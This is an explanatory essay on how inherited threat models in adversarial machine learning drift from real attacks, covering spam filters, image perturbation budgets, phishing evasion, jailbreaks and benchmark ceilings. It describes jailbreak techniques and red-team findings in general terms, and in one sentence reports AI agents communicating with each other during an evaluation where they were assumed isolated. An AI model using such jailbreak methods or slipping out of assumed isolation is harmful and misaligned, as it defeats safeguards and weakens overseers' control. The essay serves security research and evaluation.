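# Warning signs that an inherited safety threat model no longer matches real attacks

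## What a threat model assumes and how it gets carried over

A threat model describes who might attack a system, what they want, what they know and what they can do. Engineers need one before they can test a defense, because no defense stops every attacker and a test result means little unless the attacker is specified. Researchers in AI security seldom write a threat model from scratch. They adopt one from an earlier kind of system, usually with the datasets and code that came with it. This is often sensible, but an inherited threat model can keep shaping papers, benchmarks and defenses long after real attackers have stopped behaving as it describes, and in some cases they never behaved that way.

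### Four elements and one spam filter

Threat models in machine learning usually have four elements, which *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) lists as goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy. The goal is what the attacker wants to achieve. Knowledge is how much the attacker knows about the training data, the model's features and its algorithm. Capabilities are what the attacker can alter and by how much. They may include the training data or only the inputs to a finished model. Strategy is how the attacker uses this knowledge and these capabilities to reach the goal.

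Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, filled in all four for a spam filter. The filter works from a list of words. Each word $i$ has a weight $w_i$, which is positive if the word is typical of spam and negative if it is typical of legitimate mail. An email's score is

$$g(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + w_0,$$

where $x_i$ is 1 if word $i$ occurs in the email and 0 if it does not, and $w_0$ is a constant. Anything that scores below zero goes through to the inbox.

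The spammer's goal is to get the largest possible share of spam past the filter. The spammer knows everything about the finished filter, including the individual weights, but can change only spam, not legitimate mail or the training data, and can add or disguise at most $n_{\max}$ words per message. These assumptions determine the best strategy, which is to go through the words from the heaviest weight down, disguising present words that count against the message and inserting absent words that count in its favor, until the limit is reached.

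Biggio and colleagues simulated this attack on eight versions of the filter that had performed about equally well on ordinary mail. All the test spam got through once the allowance reached 30 to 50 words, depending on the version.

Any of these assumptions could be wrong about real spammers. For instance, a spammer is unlikely to know the filter's weights, and researchers assume full knowledge mainly to measure the worst case. A spammer could also put the whole message in an image, which leaves no text for a word filter to score.

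### The basic kinds of attack

An adversarial example is an input an attacker designs to make a model err. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses this broad definition, which covers the disguised spam above. Much of the literature uses the term more narrowly, for a small change to an input that the model had handled correctly. A white-box attacker can see a model's internals, such as its weights, while a black-box attacker can see only its outputs, and sometimes only a limited number of them. Data poisoning is tampering with training data to change how the trained model behaves, for example by planting a trigger that the attacker can use later.

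Language models brought two more kinds of attack. A jailbreak is an input that a user gives a language model to make it produce what its safeguards should block, such as instructions for a bomb. In indirect prompt injection, an outsider places instructions in content the model reads, such as an incoming email, to change what the model does for its user. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) explains why it matters who the attacker is. A user who jailbreaks a chatbot doesn't need stealth, but an outsider who plants instructions in someone else's email may have to work within stricter limits.

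### The standard rules for image classifiers

The threat model that researchers have copied most comes from image classification, and it fits on one line:

$$\delta_{\text{adv}} = \underset{\|\delta\|_p \,\le\, \varepsilon}{\arg\max}\; L(x + \delta,\, y)$$

Here $x$ is an image, written as a list of pixel values, and $y$ is its correct label. The attacker receives a random $x$ from the data and chooses only $\delta$, a list of changes of the same length to add to $x$ value by value. The norm $\|\delta\|_p$ is the size of the change, and $p$ determines how to measure it. With $p = \infty$ the size is the largest change to any one value, and with $p = 2$ it is straight-line distance. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest size the rules allow. $L$ is the model's loss, which grows as the model's prediction gets worse, and "arg max" selects the permitted $\delta$ that makes the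 loss largest. The attack succeeds if the model gives $x + \delta_{\text{adv}}$ any label other than $y$, though some versions of the rules require a particular wrong label.

A common budget is 8/255 with $p = \infty$. Digital images usually store each color value on a scale from 0 to 255, so the attacker may shift every value in the picture by up to eight steps.

Finding the exact maximum is usually out of the question, so attackers approximate it. The best-known method is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made central to the field. The attacker computes which direction of change in each pixel raises the loss, takes a small step that way, pulls the result back inside the budget if it has strayed out, and repeats. Computing that direction takes white-box access. Mądry and colleagues put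 the defender into the same formula:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The defender chooses the model's parameters $\theta$ to minimize the average ($\mathbb{E}$) loss over the data when the attacker makes the most damaging changes allowed by the set $S$.

The formula includes all four elements. The goal is a wrong label, the attacker's knowledge is usually complete, the capability is a bounded change to someone else's image, and the strategy is to follow the gradient. The formula leaves out who the attacker is and what they gain from a wrong label.

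### From spam filters to chatbots

The field began with familiar attackers, first spammers and then malware writers. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates it to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to a spam email could fool a linear filter. Research on evading malware detectors followed within a couple of years. The limits on what an attacker could change were practical, because people still had to be able to read the spam and the malware still had to run.

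The small-perturbation framing has another origin, in a question about smoothness rather than security. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) asked whether image networks are smooth, meaning that a tiny change to a picture leaves its label unchanged. They looked for the smallest change $r$ that would give an image $x$ a chosen wrong label $l$, minimizing $\|r\|_2$ subject to $f(x + r) = l$, where $f$ is the classifier. For every network and every image they tried, they found a change that people could hardly see. According to Biggio and Roli, the group had expected to see obvious alterations to the object or its background. The experiment depended on the change being small, because a large one would have shown nothing surprising.

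Security research adopted the assumption that attackers make only small changes anyway. Biggio and Roli call this the main misconception about such attacks. An attacker who can change an input by a certain amount has no reason to change it as little as possible, since using the full amount makes success more likely. The next assumption was a fixed budget for how much an attacker could change an input. Gilmer and colleagues, who include Ian Goodfellow, report that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy meant it as a toy problem that would be easy to score, hoping its solutions would carry over to harder ones. By 2018, well over fifty papers on defenses were using the standard rules.

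Researchers applied the same budget to text classifiers. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) uses one definition of an attack for images and text, which requires that people should not notice the change. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) traces this requirement to Szegedy and colleagues and writes it as $\mathcal{G}(x, \tilde{x}) \le \varepsilon$, where $\tilde{x}$ is the altered text and $\mathcal{G}$ is a proxy for what a reader would notice, such as the number of words changed. The requirement already fits text less well than images, because a reader can see every word an attacker replaces but cannot see a pixel change by three steps out of 255.

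After chatbots arrived, people were talking ChatGPT out of its rules, but the evidence was anecdotal. To study the problem, Carlini and colleagues openly borrowed from a field with ten years of methods for studying worst-case inputs. They let an attacker change up to 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) and ran two existing search methods. The better method succeeded up to 84% of the time against GPT-2, which had no safety training, but at most 8% of the time against Vicuna, a chatbot with such training.

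The low figure for Vicuna reflected the weakness of the search methods, so it is not good evidence that safety training works. Carlini and colleagues built cases in which they knew that a successful input existed, and the search methods failed to find it. Meanwhile, users were getting past ChatGPT's safeguards by telling it that they were researchers who needed examples of harmful text.

Researchers dropped the perturbation budget when they moved from image classifiers to jailbreaks, and they now almost always leave the attacker's text unbounded. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. The right label for an image depends on the image, so swapping a photograph of a cat for one of a dog is not an attack on a classifier. An attack has to preserve what the image shows, and a norm limit ensures this reasonably well. Bomb instructions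 are unwanted whatever the user typed, so a jailbreak needs no such limit.

Other inherited assumptions lasted longer. Automated white-box attacks on image classifiers had been strong enough that surviving one was evidence of robustness. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) warned in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that this no longer held for language models, where automated attacks often failed even against undefended models and skilled people did better. Parts of a threat model can go out of date one at a time, and dropping the most visible one does not update the rest.

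The small perturbation is still standard in the field where it originated. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) opens with a definition close to that of Szegedy and colleagues, which is harmless in a paper about how networks behave.

### Why old framings last

Threat models get carried over largely because sharing one makes results comparable. If everyone attacks the same images with the same budget, a leaderboard can rank a defense that scores 60% above one that scores 50%. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defenses against them, at the four top security conferences from 2019 to 2021, and found that 80% ran their experiments on benchmarks. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) note in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that even leading AI labs with large internal test sets fall back on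 public ones so that readers can compare their results with academic work.

Shared code also helps carry a threat model over. Mądry and colleagues published their code along with a public challenge to break their networks, and a single software library, TextAttack, includes many of the popular attacks on text classifiers. A researcher who changes the threat model loses the benefit of this shared code and has to rerun every earlier method under the new rules. Rerunning them takes a lot of computation. Beyer and colleagues give a figure of 256,000 passes through the model per prompt for GCG, a widely used jailbreak attack. Rerunning is also error-prone. When they varied only minor details of the set-up, all of them reasonable choices, the same attack on the same model succeeded between 71% and 85% of the time.

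Reviewers add to the pressure. Schwinn and colleagues urge them to discourage attacks that lack open-source code or fall outside established benchmarks. There is good reason for this advice, since loose evaluation let dozens of broken image defenses get published. But reviewers who follow it will also tend to reject papers whose attacker does something no benchmark includes. Schwinn and colleagues concede that simplified settings may widen the gap between research and real threats.

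There is also an intellectual argument for the old norm-bounded test. A model that fails when someone slightly changes the pixels in an image will presumably fail against an attacker with more freedom, so Rando and colleagues describe passing the test as a necessary but not sufficient condition for robustness. This is a reason to take a failure seriously, but much less of a reason to trust a pass.

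### Never realistic, or no longer realistic

Some inherited threat models never described a real attacker. The leading candidate is the threat model in which an attacker makes an invisible change to an image. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would need to do this and did not find a compelling case. Other threat models described attackers well at first but became outdated.

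Email spam is a clear example of a threat model going stale. Spammers used to get past text filters by misspelling telltale words and padding messages with innocent ones, and a threat model that let them alter words fairly described what they did. In 2005, as Biggio and Roli recount, spammers began to put the message inside an attached image, and large volumes of image spam followed in 2006 and 2007. Defenders responded with software that extracts text from images, and spammers then added noise to the images to defeat it. The spammers' goal stayed the same throughout, but the threat model's assumptions about their capabilities had gone out of date. Image spam later declined, so an outdated threat model can also partly come to match real attacks again.

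Researchers can repair a stale threat model by comparing attacks from before and after the change and rewriting the element that changed. The old results remain good evidence about the old attacker. They can't repair a threat model that was never realistic this way, because it never matched real attacks. The number of papers that have used it is no evidence that it describes any real attacker, though readers may still learn a good deal from those papers about how models behave.

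Four signs suggest that an inherited threat model no longer matches real attacks. First, attackers ignore a constraint that the model places on them and still succeed. Second, a conclusion, such as which of two defenses is better, reverses when someone changes a number that was chosen without a security reason. Third, defenses keep passing the benchmark while the incidents they should prevent keep happening. Fourth, the attacks researchers publish differ from those in incident records.

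## Attackers who ignore the assumed constraint

A threat model limits what its attacker may do, but a real attacker will break that limit whenever doing so helps. Often the forbidden move is also easier. One way to check for this sign is to ask whether someone with the attacker's goal would choose to stay within the constraint. Gilmer and colleagues asked a tougher version of this question about research on image defenses, which was whether such a person would prefer a small computed perturbation to an attack that involves no machine learning.

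The standard rules for image classifiers don't contain enough information to judge whether an attacker would keep to the assumed constraint. An evaluator also has to name a product, a person who would attack it and what that person would gain, then list the available attacks and estimate the effort each takes. For that estimate, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, recommend an old idea from computer security called the work factor, which is the effort an attacker must spend to succeed. If a defense makes small perturbations harder but a cruder attack stays easy, the attacker can reach the same goal with about as much effort as before.

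### Five sets of permitted moves

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by whether they choose their starting input and by what their changes to it must preserve. This gives five action spaces, meaning sets of inputs an attacker can submit.

| Action space | Starting point | What the attacker must preserve | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A random input | Everything a person could notice | No compelling case |
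| Content-preserving perturbation | A random input | The content, such as the identity of the person in a picture | Illegally streaming a pay-per-view match |
| Non-suspicious input | Attacker's choice | The appearance of a genuine input | Walking past face recognition while guards watch |
| Content-constrained input | Attacker's choice | A payload, such as an advertisement or working malicious code | Spam and malware |
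| Unconstrained input | Attacker's choice | Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone |

The first row is much stricter than the second. An indistinguishable change has to look the same as the original when the two are compared, and in most situations nobody has the original. A guard who sees a man in a good mask does not know what the man's real face looks like, so the mask only has to look like a face.

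The standard rules come closest to the first row, though norms are a poor proxy for what people see. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a product whose attackers would have to keep their changes invisible and found none. They did find many attackers who would benefit from subtlety, because a subtle attack is easier to deny and may go on longer before anyone notices. But if a defense stops only invisible changes, an attacker who merely prefers subtlety will make a visible change or start from a different image.

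The search dates from 2018, and Gilmer and colleagues describe their scenarios as sketches. Better evidence came two years later from Evtimov and colleagues, who had full access to deployed machine learning systems at Microsoft with millions of users. They concluded that most of the attackers who matter cannot make small changes to a model's input, and that nobody can restrict attackers to small changes. The usual threat model therefore overstates what many attackers can do, because a camera stands between them and the pixels that reach the model. It also understates the power of attackers who do control the pixels, for instance when they upload pictures to a cloud service, because they can replace the whole picture. Evtimov and colleagues name no products and give no counts, so readers have to trust their account.

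A limit on the attacker is not itself a bad sign. Gilmer and colleagues exempt some earlier spam research from their criticism, even though it capped the number of changes an attacker could make, because it gave a realistic reason for the cap, which is that spam has to stay readable.

### The stop sign and the boxing match

Papers on image defenses often use a stop sign as their motivating example. An attacker alters the sign slightly, and a self-driving car misreads it and drives into the intersection. Researchers have made such signs with stickers, but Gilmer and colleagues point out that the alterations were obvious. The signs still took effort and expertise to make, and stickers that fool one model may not fool the one in a particular car.

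Someone who wants to cause a crash at that intersection could instead put a bag over the stop sign, cover it with a picture of another sign, or knock it over. Knocking it over requires no knowledge of machine learning, and it always works, whatever the light or viewing angle, because there is no sign left to classify. Signs also fall over in the wind, so the designers of a self-driving car have to deal with missing stop signs even if nobody attacks. A car that can do this safely is already protected against much of what an attacker could achieve with stickers, but a classifier that withstands stickers doesn't help when the sign has been knocked over.

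The sticker attack does have the advantage that it might last longer. A road crew will put a fallen sign back up, but it might leave a sign with a few odd stickers alone for months. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge this sort of benefit from subtlety, and some attackers might think it worth the extra effort. The change only has to be unremarkable to people driving past, not invisible.

In other motivating stories, the attacker also has a better option than the one assumed. In one, a driver alters a license plate so that a traffic camera misreads it. People may review the photographs, and anyone ticketed by mistake can contest the ticket, so the driver would do better with a clear spray that ruins the photograph for both software and people. In another, an intruder wears specially printed glasses so that face recognition mistakes him for somebody else. If there is a guard at the door, a realistic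 prosthetic disguise would work better because it fools the guard too.

These cases suggest why it is so hard to find a realistic attack that needs an invisible perturbation. The attacker needs one only when someone is watching the input closely enough to notice a crude change but will not notice that the system then gave the wrong answer. A crude change is enough when nobody is watching, and fooling the model alone is not enough when somebody checks its answers.

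Unlike the stop sign attack, attacks on pay-per-view broadcasts are known to occur. A pirate wants to stream a boxing match to people who have not paid, and the streaming site runs software that compares uploads with the copyrighted broadcast. The fight must remain watchable, but viewers who want the stream will put up with a cropped picture, a wide border or a broadcast re-filmed from a television screen. Re-filming changes nearly every pixel, usually by far more than the eight steps out of 255 that a common budget allows, so a guarantee covering changes up to that budget does not apply to the re-filmed match. A useful threat model for this site would let the attacker do anything that leaves the fight watchable, which is harder to write as a formula but describes what pirates do.

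### What phishers did

Phishing is better evidence of what attackers have done than the stop sign and license plate examples, which show what a sensible attacker would do. A phishing page imitates a company's login page to steal passwords. Some detectors compare a page's appearance, especially its logo, with the brands that phishers often copy.

Apruzzese and colleagues examined one commercial phishing detector's logs for the 40 web domains that phishers imitated most in July 2022. The detector, which combines several image classifiers, analyzed hundreds of thousands of inputs that month and flagged 9,174 as uncertain, so a human analyst had to review them. Two of the researchers went through the flagged screenshots, asking of each, "can this be an adversarial example?" They stopped after about 4,600 pages, when they had 100 candidates. The pages they discarded were unlike the detector's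 training data, for example because a brand had introduced a new logo.

They then worked out what had confused the detector in the 100 candidates:

| Evasive strategy | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No visual logo | 13 |
| Different visual logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Multiple forms or images | 10 |
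| Background patterns | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" wording | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 because some pages combined several tricks. Six pages had neither a logo nor a company name. Anybody could see the changes to these pages, which breaks the rule that a perturbation must be imperceptible. Many of the tricks keep software from reading text inside an image, and phishers had been using such tricks for decades.

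Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they cannot prove the attackers used no gradients, since a finished page seldom shows how it was made. The sample also contained only pages that the detector could not classify confidently. A page that fooled the detector completely would have received a confident pass and been left out, so the sample would presumably miss well-optimized attacks. The study is good evidence that phishers make crude, visible changes and that these cause trouble for a commercial detector, but it is weaker evidence about what else phishers do.

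Ji, Lee and colleagues (2024) fill part of this gap in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* by examining phishing pages that detectors had missed outright. They collected 451,514 pages from addresses reported to an industry clearinghouse between July 2021 and July 2023, and ran six detectors from the research literature on them (a seventh was too slow to run on more than a sample). They then inspected 1,000 misses from each of the six. For the four detectors that rely on logos, pages with visible differences made up 35%, 56%, 74% and 76% of the misses. Not all of these were deliberate evasion. The largest visible category for one detector, Phishpedia, was outdated logos, at 19% of its misses, and a phisher may use an old logo out of carelessness.

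The remaining misses had logos that looked right to a person. Some scored slightly below the detector's similarity threshold for raising an alarm, which Ji and colleagues say could indicate subtle manipulation. Phishpedia's threshold is 0.83, and 190 of the 206 such logos they analyzed for it scored between 0.6 and 0.83. This is suggestive at most, because any logo the detector missed must have scored below the threshold, and ordinary near misses would have similar scores.

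Ji and colleagues also ran an experiment that helps show whether a phisher would choose the small perturbation. They took screenshots of 110 brands' own web pages, paired them with misspelled web addresses of the kind phishers register, and altered the logos in various ways. Phishpedia caught 68% of the fakes when the logo was untouched, 58% when it was perturbed by projected gradient descent, and 11% when it was deleted. PhishIntention, a stricter detector, caught 24%, 20%, and under 1%. They tried the same perturbed images on every detector, so a phisher who tuned the perturbation to one of them might do better, though deleting a logo takes no tuning.

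Deleting the logo from a fake login page probably makes it convince fewer victims. Phishers have to persuade a hurried person that the page is genuine, and a threat model for phishing should use that as the constraint on them.

The effort of computing gradients is at most part of the reason attackers avoid them. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who says that the main effort goes into engineering a tool that produces varied attacks with no telltale pattern, not into the optimization. The best method also depends on which resources the attacker lacks. In a 2021 contest, teams had to alter ten phishing pages so that they evaded seven detectors while looking unchanged, and teams that used fewer queries to the detectors ranked higher. Four teams succeeded with all ten pages against all seven detectors. The winning team had planned to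 copy the detectors, which takes many queries, but switched to editing the pages' code by hand and needed only 320. Its two members took 42 days, partly because they waited to see how rivals did. The third-placed entrant, working alone, used 608 queries but finished on day 12, so a phisher short of time might well prefer that entrant's method.

### Why jailbreaks have no natural bound

The previous section explained why jailbreak research dropped the perturbation budget. Comparing what counts as success against an image classifier and against a language model makes the reason more exact. Let $c(x)$ be the label that a careful person would give an image $x$, and $f(x)$ the label that the model gives. An altered image $x'$ fools the model if

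$$f(x') \neq c(x').$$

To score an attack, researchers need the correct label $c(x')$ for each altered image $x'$, but they cannot ask a person to label every one. So they start from an image $x$ whose label $c(x)$ they know, and limit the change so tightly that $c(x)$ must also be the correct label for $x'$.

A jailbreak has a different condition for success. If $H$ is a judgment of whether a piece of text is harmful, and $f(x')$ is now the text that the language model produces, the attack works when

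$$H(f(x')) = 1.$$

There is no longer an original input $x$ to measure a distance from, which is why Rando and colleagues say that no meaningful bound exists. A user who wants bomb instructions cares only about getting the answer, and can set up a role play, build up to the request over a long conversation, or add a string of gibberish found by an algorithm.

Attackers who have a model's weights can go beyond changing the prompt and retrain the model or delete parts of it until it complies. This is a serious attack on a language model because retraining can bring out the harmful knowledge the attacker wants. It would be pointless against an image classifier, since anyone can train one to give wrong answers. Rando and colleagues do see a need to exclude cases where a model repeats a harmful text on request, because the attacker learns nothing new. This exclusion is based on what the attacker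 gains and does not limit how the prompt may look.

A jailbreaker has little apparent reason to stay inside a perturbation budget. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes what Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's products to find weaknesses, learned from more than 80 operations. Basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. One model that accepted text and images usually refused typed requests for illegal content, but often complied when the team laid the instructions over a picture. Gradient-based methods usually need full access to the model, which most commercial products do not give.

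A red team only imitates attackers, so its results show which attacks are possible, not how often real attackers use them. Bullwinkel and colleagues do observe that hand-written jailbreaks circulate on online forums far more widely than optimized strings, but they give no figures.

*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) tries to restore a bound by limiting the attacker to prompts below a certain perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is, calculated here from the frequencies of short sequences of words. This rules out most gibberish. The experiments included five attacks, two of which search for effective strings and could be adapted to work within the limit. The bound is workable and makes attacks easier to compare, but it does not refute Rando and colleagues, since it restricts how improbable the text can be and does not measure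 distance from an original prompt. A jailbreaker has a reason to stay within the limit only if the product filters out improbable text, and someone who writes a role play in plain English probably does so without trying.

Researchers can sometimes prove that no attack within a fixed bound succeeds, but they lose that option when they drop the bound. Rando and colleagues consider the reply that the field could invent similar toy problems for language models, such as jailbreaks limited to a fixed-length prefix, but has chosen not to because it wants to study real attackers. The unbounded threat model describes jailbreakers better, but researchers find it harder to measure anything with it.

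Assumptions about capabilities can fail in the same way as assumptions about input limits. METR, an AI evaluation group, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 AI agents communicated with one another during a July 2026 OpenAI evaluation in which they were assumed to be isolated.

### Is surviving small changes at least necessary?

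Defenders of the standard rules can grant nearly all of this and still reply that surviving small changes is necessary for security, even if it is not sufficient. Let $S$ be the set of small changes and $A$ the set of everything the attacker can do. If $S$ lies inside $A$, a model that withstands all of $A$ also withstands all of $S$. Rando and colleagues add that if researchers can't solve a carefully limited problem, they have little hope of solving the open-ended one.

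The logic is sound, but it does not imply that a model that withstands $S$ is any safer against the rest of $A$. Researchers have tested whether it is.

Gilmer and colleagues tested the defense by Mądry and colleagues for MNIST, a set of small pictures of handwritten digits. At the time, nobody had broken the defense under its own rules, which let an attacker change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Gilmer and colleagues let the attacker change the background without limit, but not the digit or a narrow margin around it. A person could still read every digit, but the defense's accuracy fell to 0%. In a second attack, they drew a line across the picture at a random angle and tried again if the model still classified the digit correctly. Fooling the model took a median of six tries and required no knowledge of how it worked.

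MNIST is tiny and drawing on the background is an extreme change, but larger experiments with other distortions gave similar results. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) devised four new kinds of attack on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and found that existing defenses gave little protection against kinds they had not been trained on. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) tested 32 attacks of five types on models trained on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Training a model to withstand elastic deformation, which warps the picture, sometimes left it weaker against other types of change. Developers who train a model against one kind of attack therefore still need to know which kinds to expect.

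The word "necessary" also depends on two conditions, one of which is that $S$ lies inside $A$. This may not hold for the attackers Evtimov and colleagues describe, who cannot alter a model's input directly. If it doesn't, a model's failure on the small-change test reveals a fact about the model but doesn't give those attackers an attack.

The other condition is that no change in $S$ alters the right answer. If the budget is large enough to turn a 3 into something people read as an 8, a model that gives the same label to everything within the budget will wrongly call the altered picture a 3. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, showed that attackers can exploit this by changing a picture's true label while the model's answer stays the same. Classifiers trained to withstand norm-bounded changes were more vulnerable to this attack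 than undefended ones. A smaller budget helps only in part. According to *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), training for robustness made models insensitive to changes that should have altered their answers, even within conservative bounds. For a small enough budget, the necessary condition still holds logically, but the usual way of meeting it can create another vulnerability.

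Many of the defenses that Gilmer and colleagues reviewed raised the model's error rate on normal inputs. That makes a "test set attack" easier, in which the attacker submits unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong. Whether such a defense is worth using depends on how often attackers appear and what they do. Gilmer and colleagues calculate that one defense beats having no defense only if attackers who follow the assumed threat model are present at least 7.1% of the time.

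Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed in the same paper about how to count errors. He thought security depends on whether attackers can easily find a mistake, repeat it at will and use it against many models, and depends little on how many mistakes a model could make. Small perturbations often let attackers do all three. He accepted that the conditions a product will face should determine the balance between ordinary accuracy and resistance to attack. Defenders who want to use the 7.1% figure still have to find out what their own attackers do.

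## Conclusions that change with an arbitrary number

A defender can compare Gilmer and colleagues' 7.1% threshold with how often attackers are actually present. Many other numbers in AI security research do not come from observing attackers. Researchers needed a value to run an experiment, so they picked one, and later papers kept it. This becomes a warning sign when a headline result holds at the usual value but fails at an equally reasonable one.

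### How to run a sensitivity check

The way to test for this sign is to move the number and see what happens to the conclusion. Suppose defenses A and B score $R_A(n)$ and $R_B(n)$ when the chosen number is $n$, and a paper ranks A first because it scores higher at the usual value $n_0$. The check follows the difference

$$d(n) = R_A(n) - R_B(n)$$

across the plausible range of $n$. If $d(n)$ stays positive, the choice of $n_0$ did not decide the ranking. If it turns negative somewhere, the ranking is worth little until somebody finds out which part of the range real attackers occupy.

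The evaluator has to rerun the attacks at each value, because a result at one value may not hold at the next. The MNIST defense by Mądry and colleagues, trained against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, barely resisted changes of up to 0.4.

Choosing the range takes the most judgment. Almost any result will reverse if the range is wide enough, so each end needs a justification, such as what attackers have done or what a product allows. Sometimes the unit is arbitrary rather than the value. Assuming that an attacker controls a fixed share of a dataset or a fixed number of documents can look the same in a single experiment, but the two assumptions lead to opposite predictions about what happens as the dataset grows.

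### What 8/255 allows

The most familiar arbitrary number is the perturbation budget ε. The usual test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three color values per pixel, or 3,072 values. A budget of 8/255 in the maximum norm ($p = \infty$) lets the attacker change each value by up to eight steps, about 3% of the scale.

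Shifting the whole picture one pixel to the left is a far larger change under this norm. Wherever a black area meets a white one, a value changes by 255 steps, about 32 times the budget. The rules therefore forbid the shift, which hardly anyone would notice, but allow an algorithm to make 3,072 coordinated changes chosen to do the most damage.

The choice of norm is just as arbitrary. In straight-line distance ($p = 2$), changing all 3,072 values by eight steps has size $\sqrt{3072} \times 8/255 \approx 1.74$, and turning a single black pixel white has size $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$. These changes are about equally large when $p = 2$, but the single-pixel change is about 32 times larger when $p = \infty$.

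RobustBench, a public leaderboard for image defenses, adds a note when an entry used a perturbation limit of 7.9/255 instead of 8/255. This precision keeps entries comparable, but it makes the test look better founded than it is, because no evidence about attackers supports choosing 8/255 over 4/255 or 12/255.

### Why scores level off near 90%

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues asked why this benchmark had remained unsolved for so long. The best networks classified nearly all ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, but accuracy under attack had barely passed 70%. One possible reason was that the networks were too small or had too little training data.

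To find out, they trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic pictures of varying quality. They then fitted formulas that predict the loss $L$. For training pictures of perfect quality, one of these formulas is

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants estimated from the training runs. As $N$ and $D$ grow, the first two terms shrink toward zero, but $E$ stays. Converted into accuracy, this floor means that scores under attack level off near 90%. Even getting there would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips.

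Their best network scored 73.71%, a record in 2024. RobustBench still ranked it first in April 2026. A later entry seemed to reach 75.28%, but a stronger attack lowered its score to 73.10%.

To understand the ceiling, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 of 10,000 attacked pictures that had fooled their best network. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to classify them. Assuming people would classify the other 7,371 correctly, average human accuracy on the full set was 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. Many of the pictures no longer matched their labels, either because they had become too vague to recognize or because they clearly showed something else, as with a horse that no longer looked like one. The team judged 727 of them invalid, or 7% of the whole test set.

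A model can therefore get a perfect score on this benchmark only by giving some pictures labels that people would reject. Leaving out the invalid pictures raises the record network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. That gain is larger than the three-point gap between first and fifth place on the leaderboard. The order might well stay the same, since every entry faces the same rules. But the test generates new attacked pictures for each network, and nobody has counted the invalid ones for the other networks.

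The human figures are rough. All three people belonged to the research team, and they did only about 25% better on the unaltered versions of these pictures. They therefore misread more than a tenth of those too, so the attack did not cause all of their errors. The count of 727 also depends on another chosen number. A picture counted as valid if one person labeled it correctly with high confidence, or if any two of the four raters got it right. Under a stricter rule, more pictures would have counted as invalid.

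### When a change alters the right answer

A smaller ε would leave fewer invalid pictures, but it would also leave out more changes that people consider harmless. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues show that no value of ε avoids both problems. Let $c(x)$ again be the label that a careful person would give a picture $x$. The smallest change that turns it into a picture of something else has size

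$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min \{\, \|\Delta\| : c(x + \Delta) \neq c(x) \,\},$$

where $x + \Delta$ must still show something recognizable. Norms are a poor measure of what people see, so for many pictures there are also changes larger than $\varepsilon^*(x)$ that leave the right label alone.

If the budget is below $\varepsilon^*(x)$, a model can pass the test and still fail on larger changes that are harmless. This is excessive sensitivity, the usual worry about adversarial examples. If the budget is above $\varepsilon^*(x)$, a model that passes must keep its old answer even when the right answer has changed. This is excessive invariance, the weakness that Jacobsen's attack exploits.

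One example starts with a photograph of a goldfinch. Replacing the bird with a pineapple changes the image by 19 in straight-line distance. Random noise of the same size is invisible. A model should change its answer for the pineapple and ignore the noise, so a rule based only on the size of the change must get one of them wrong.

A better measure of distance would solve this, but finding one is as hard as the original problem. If a measure always placed pictures with the same label closer together than pictures with different labels, anyone could use it to classify a new picture perfectly by comparing the picture with one labeled example of each class and choosing the nearest.

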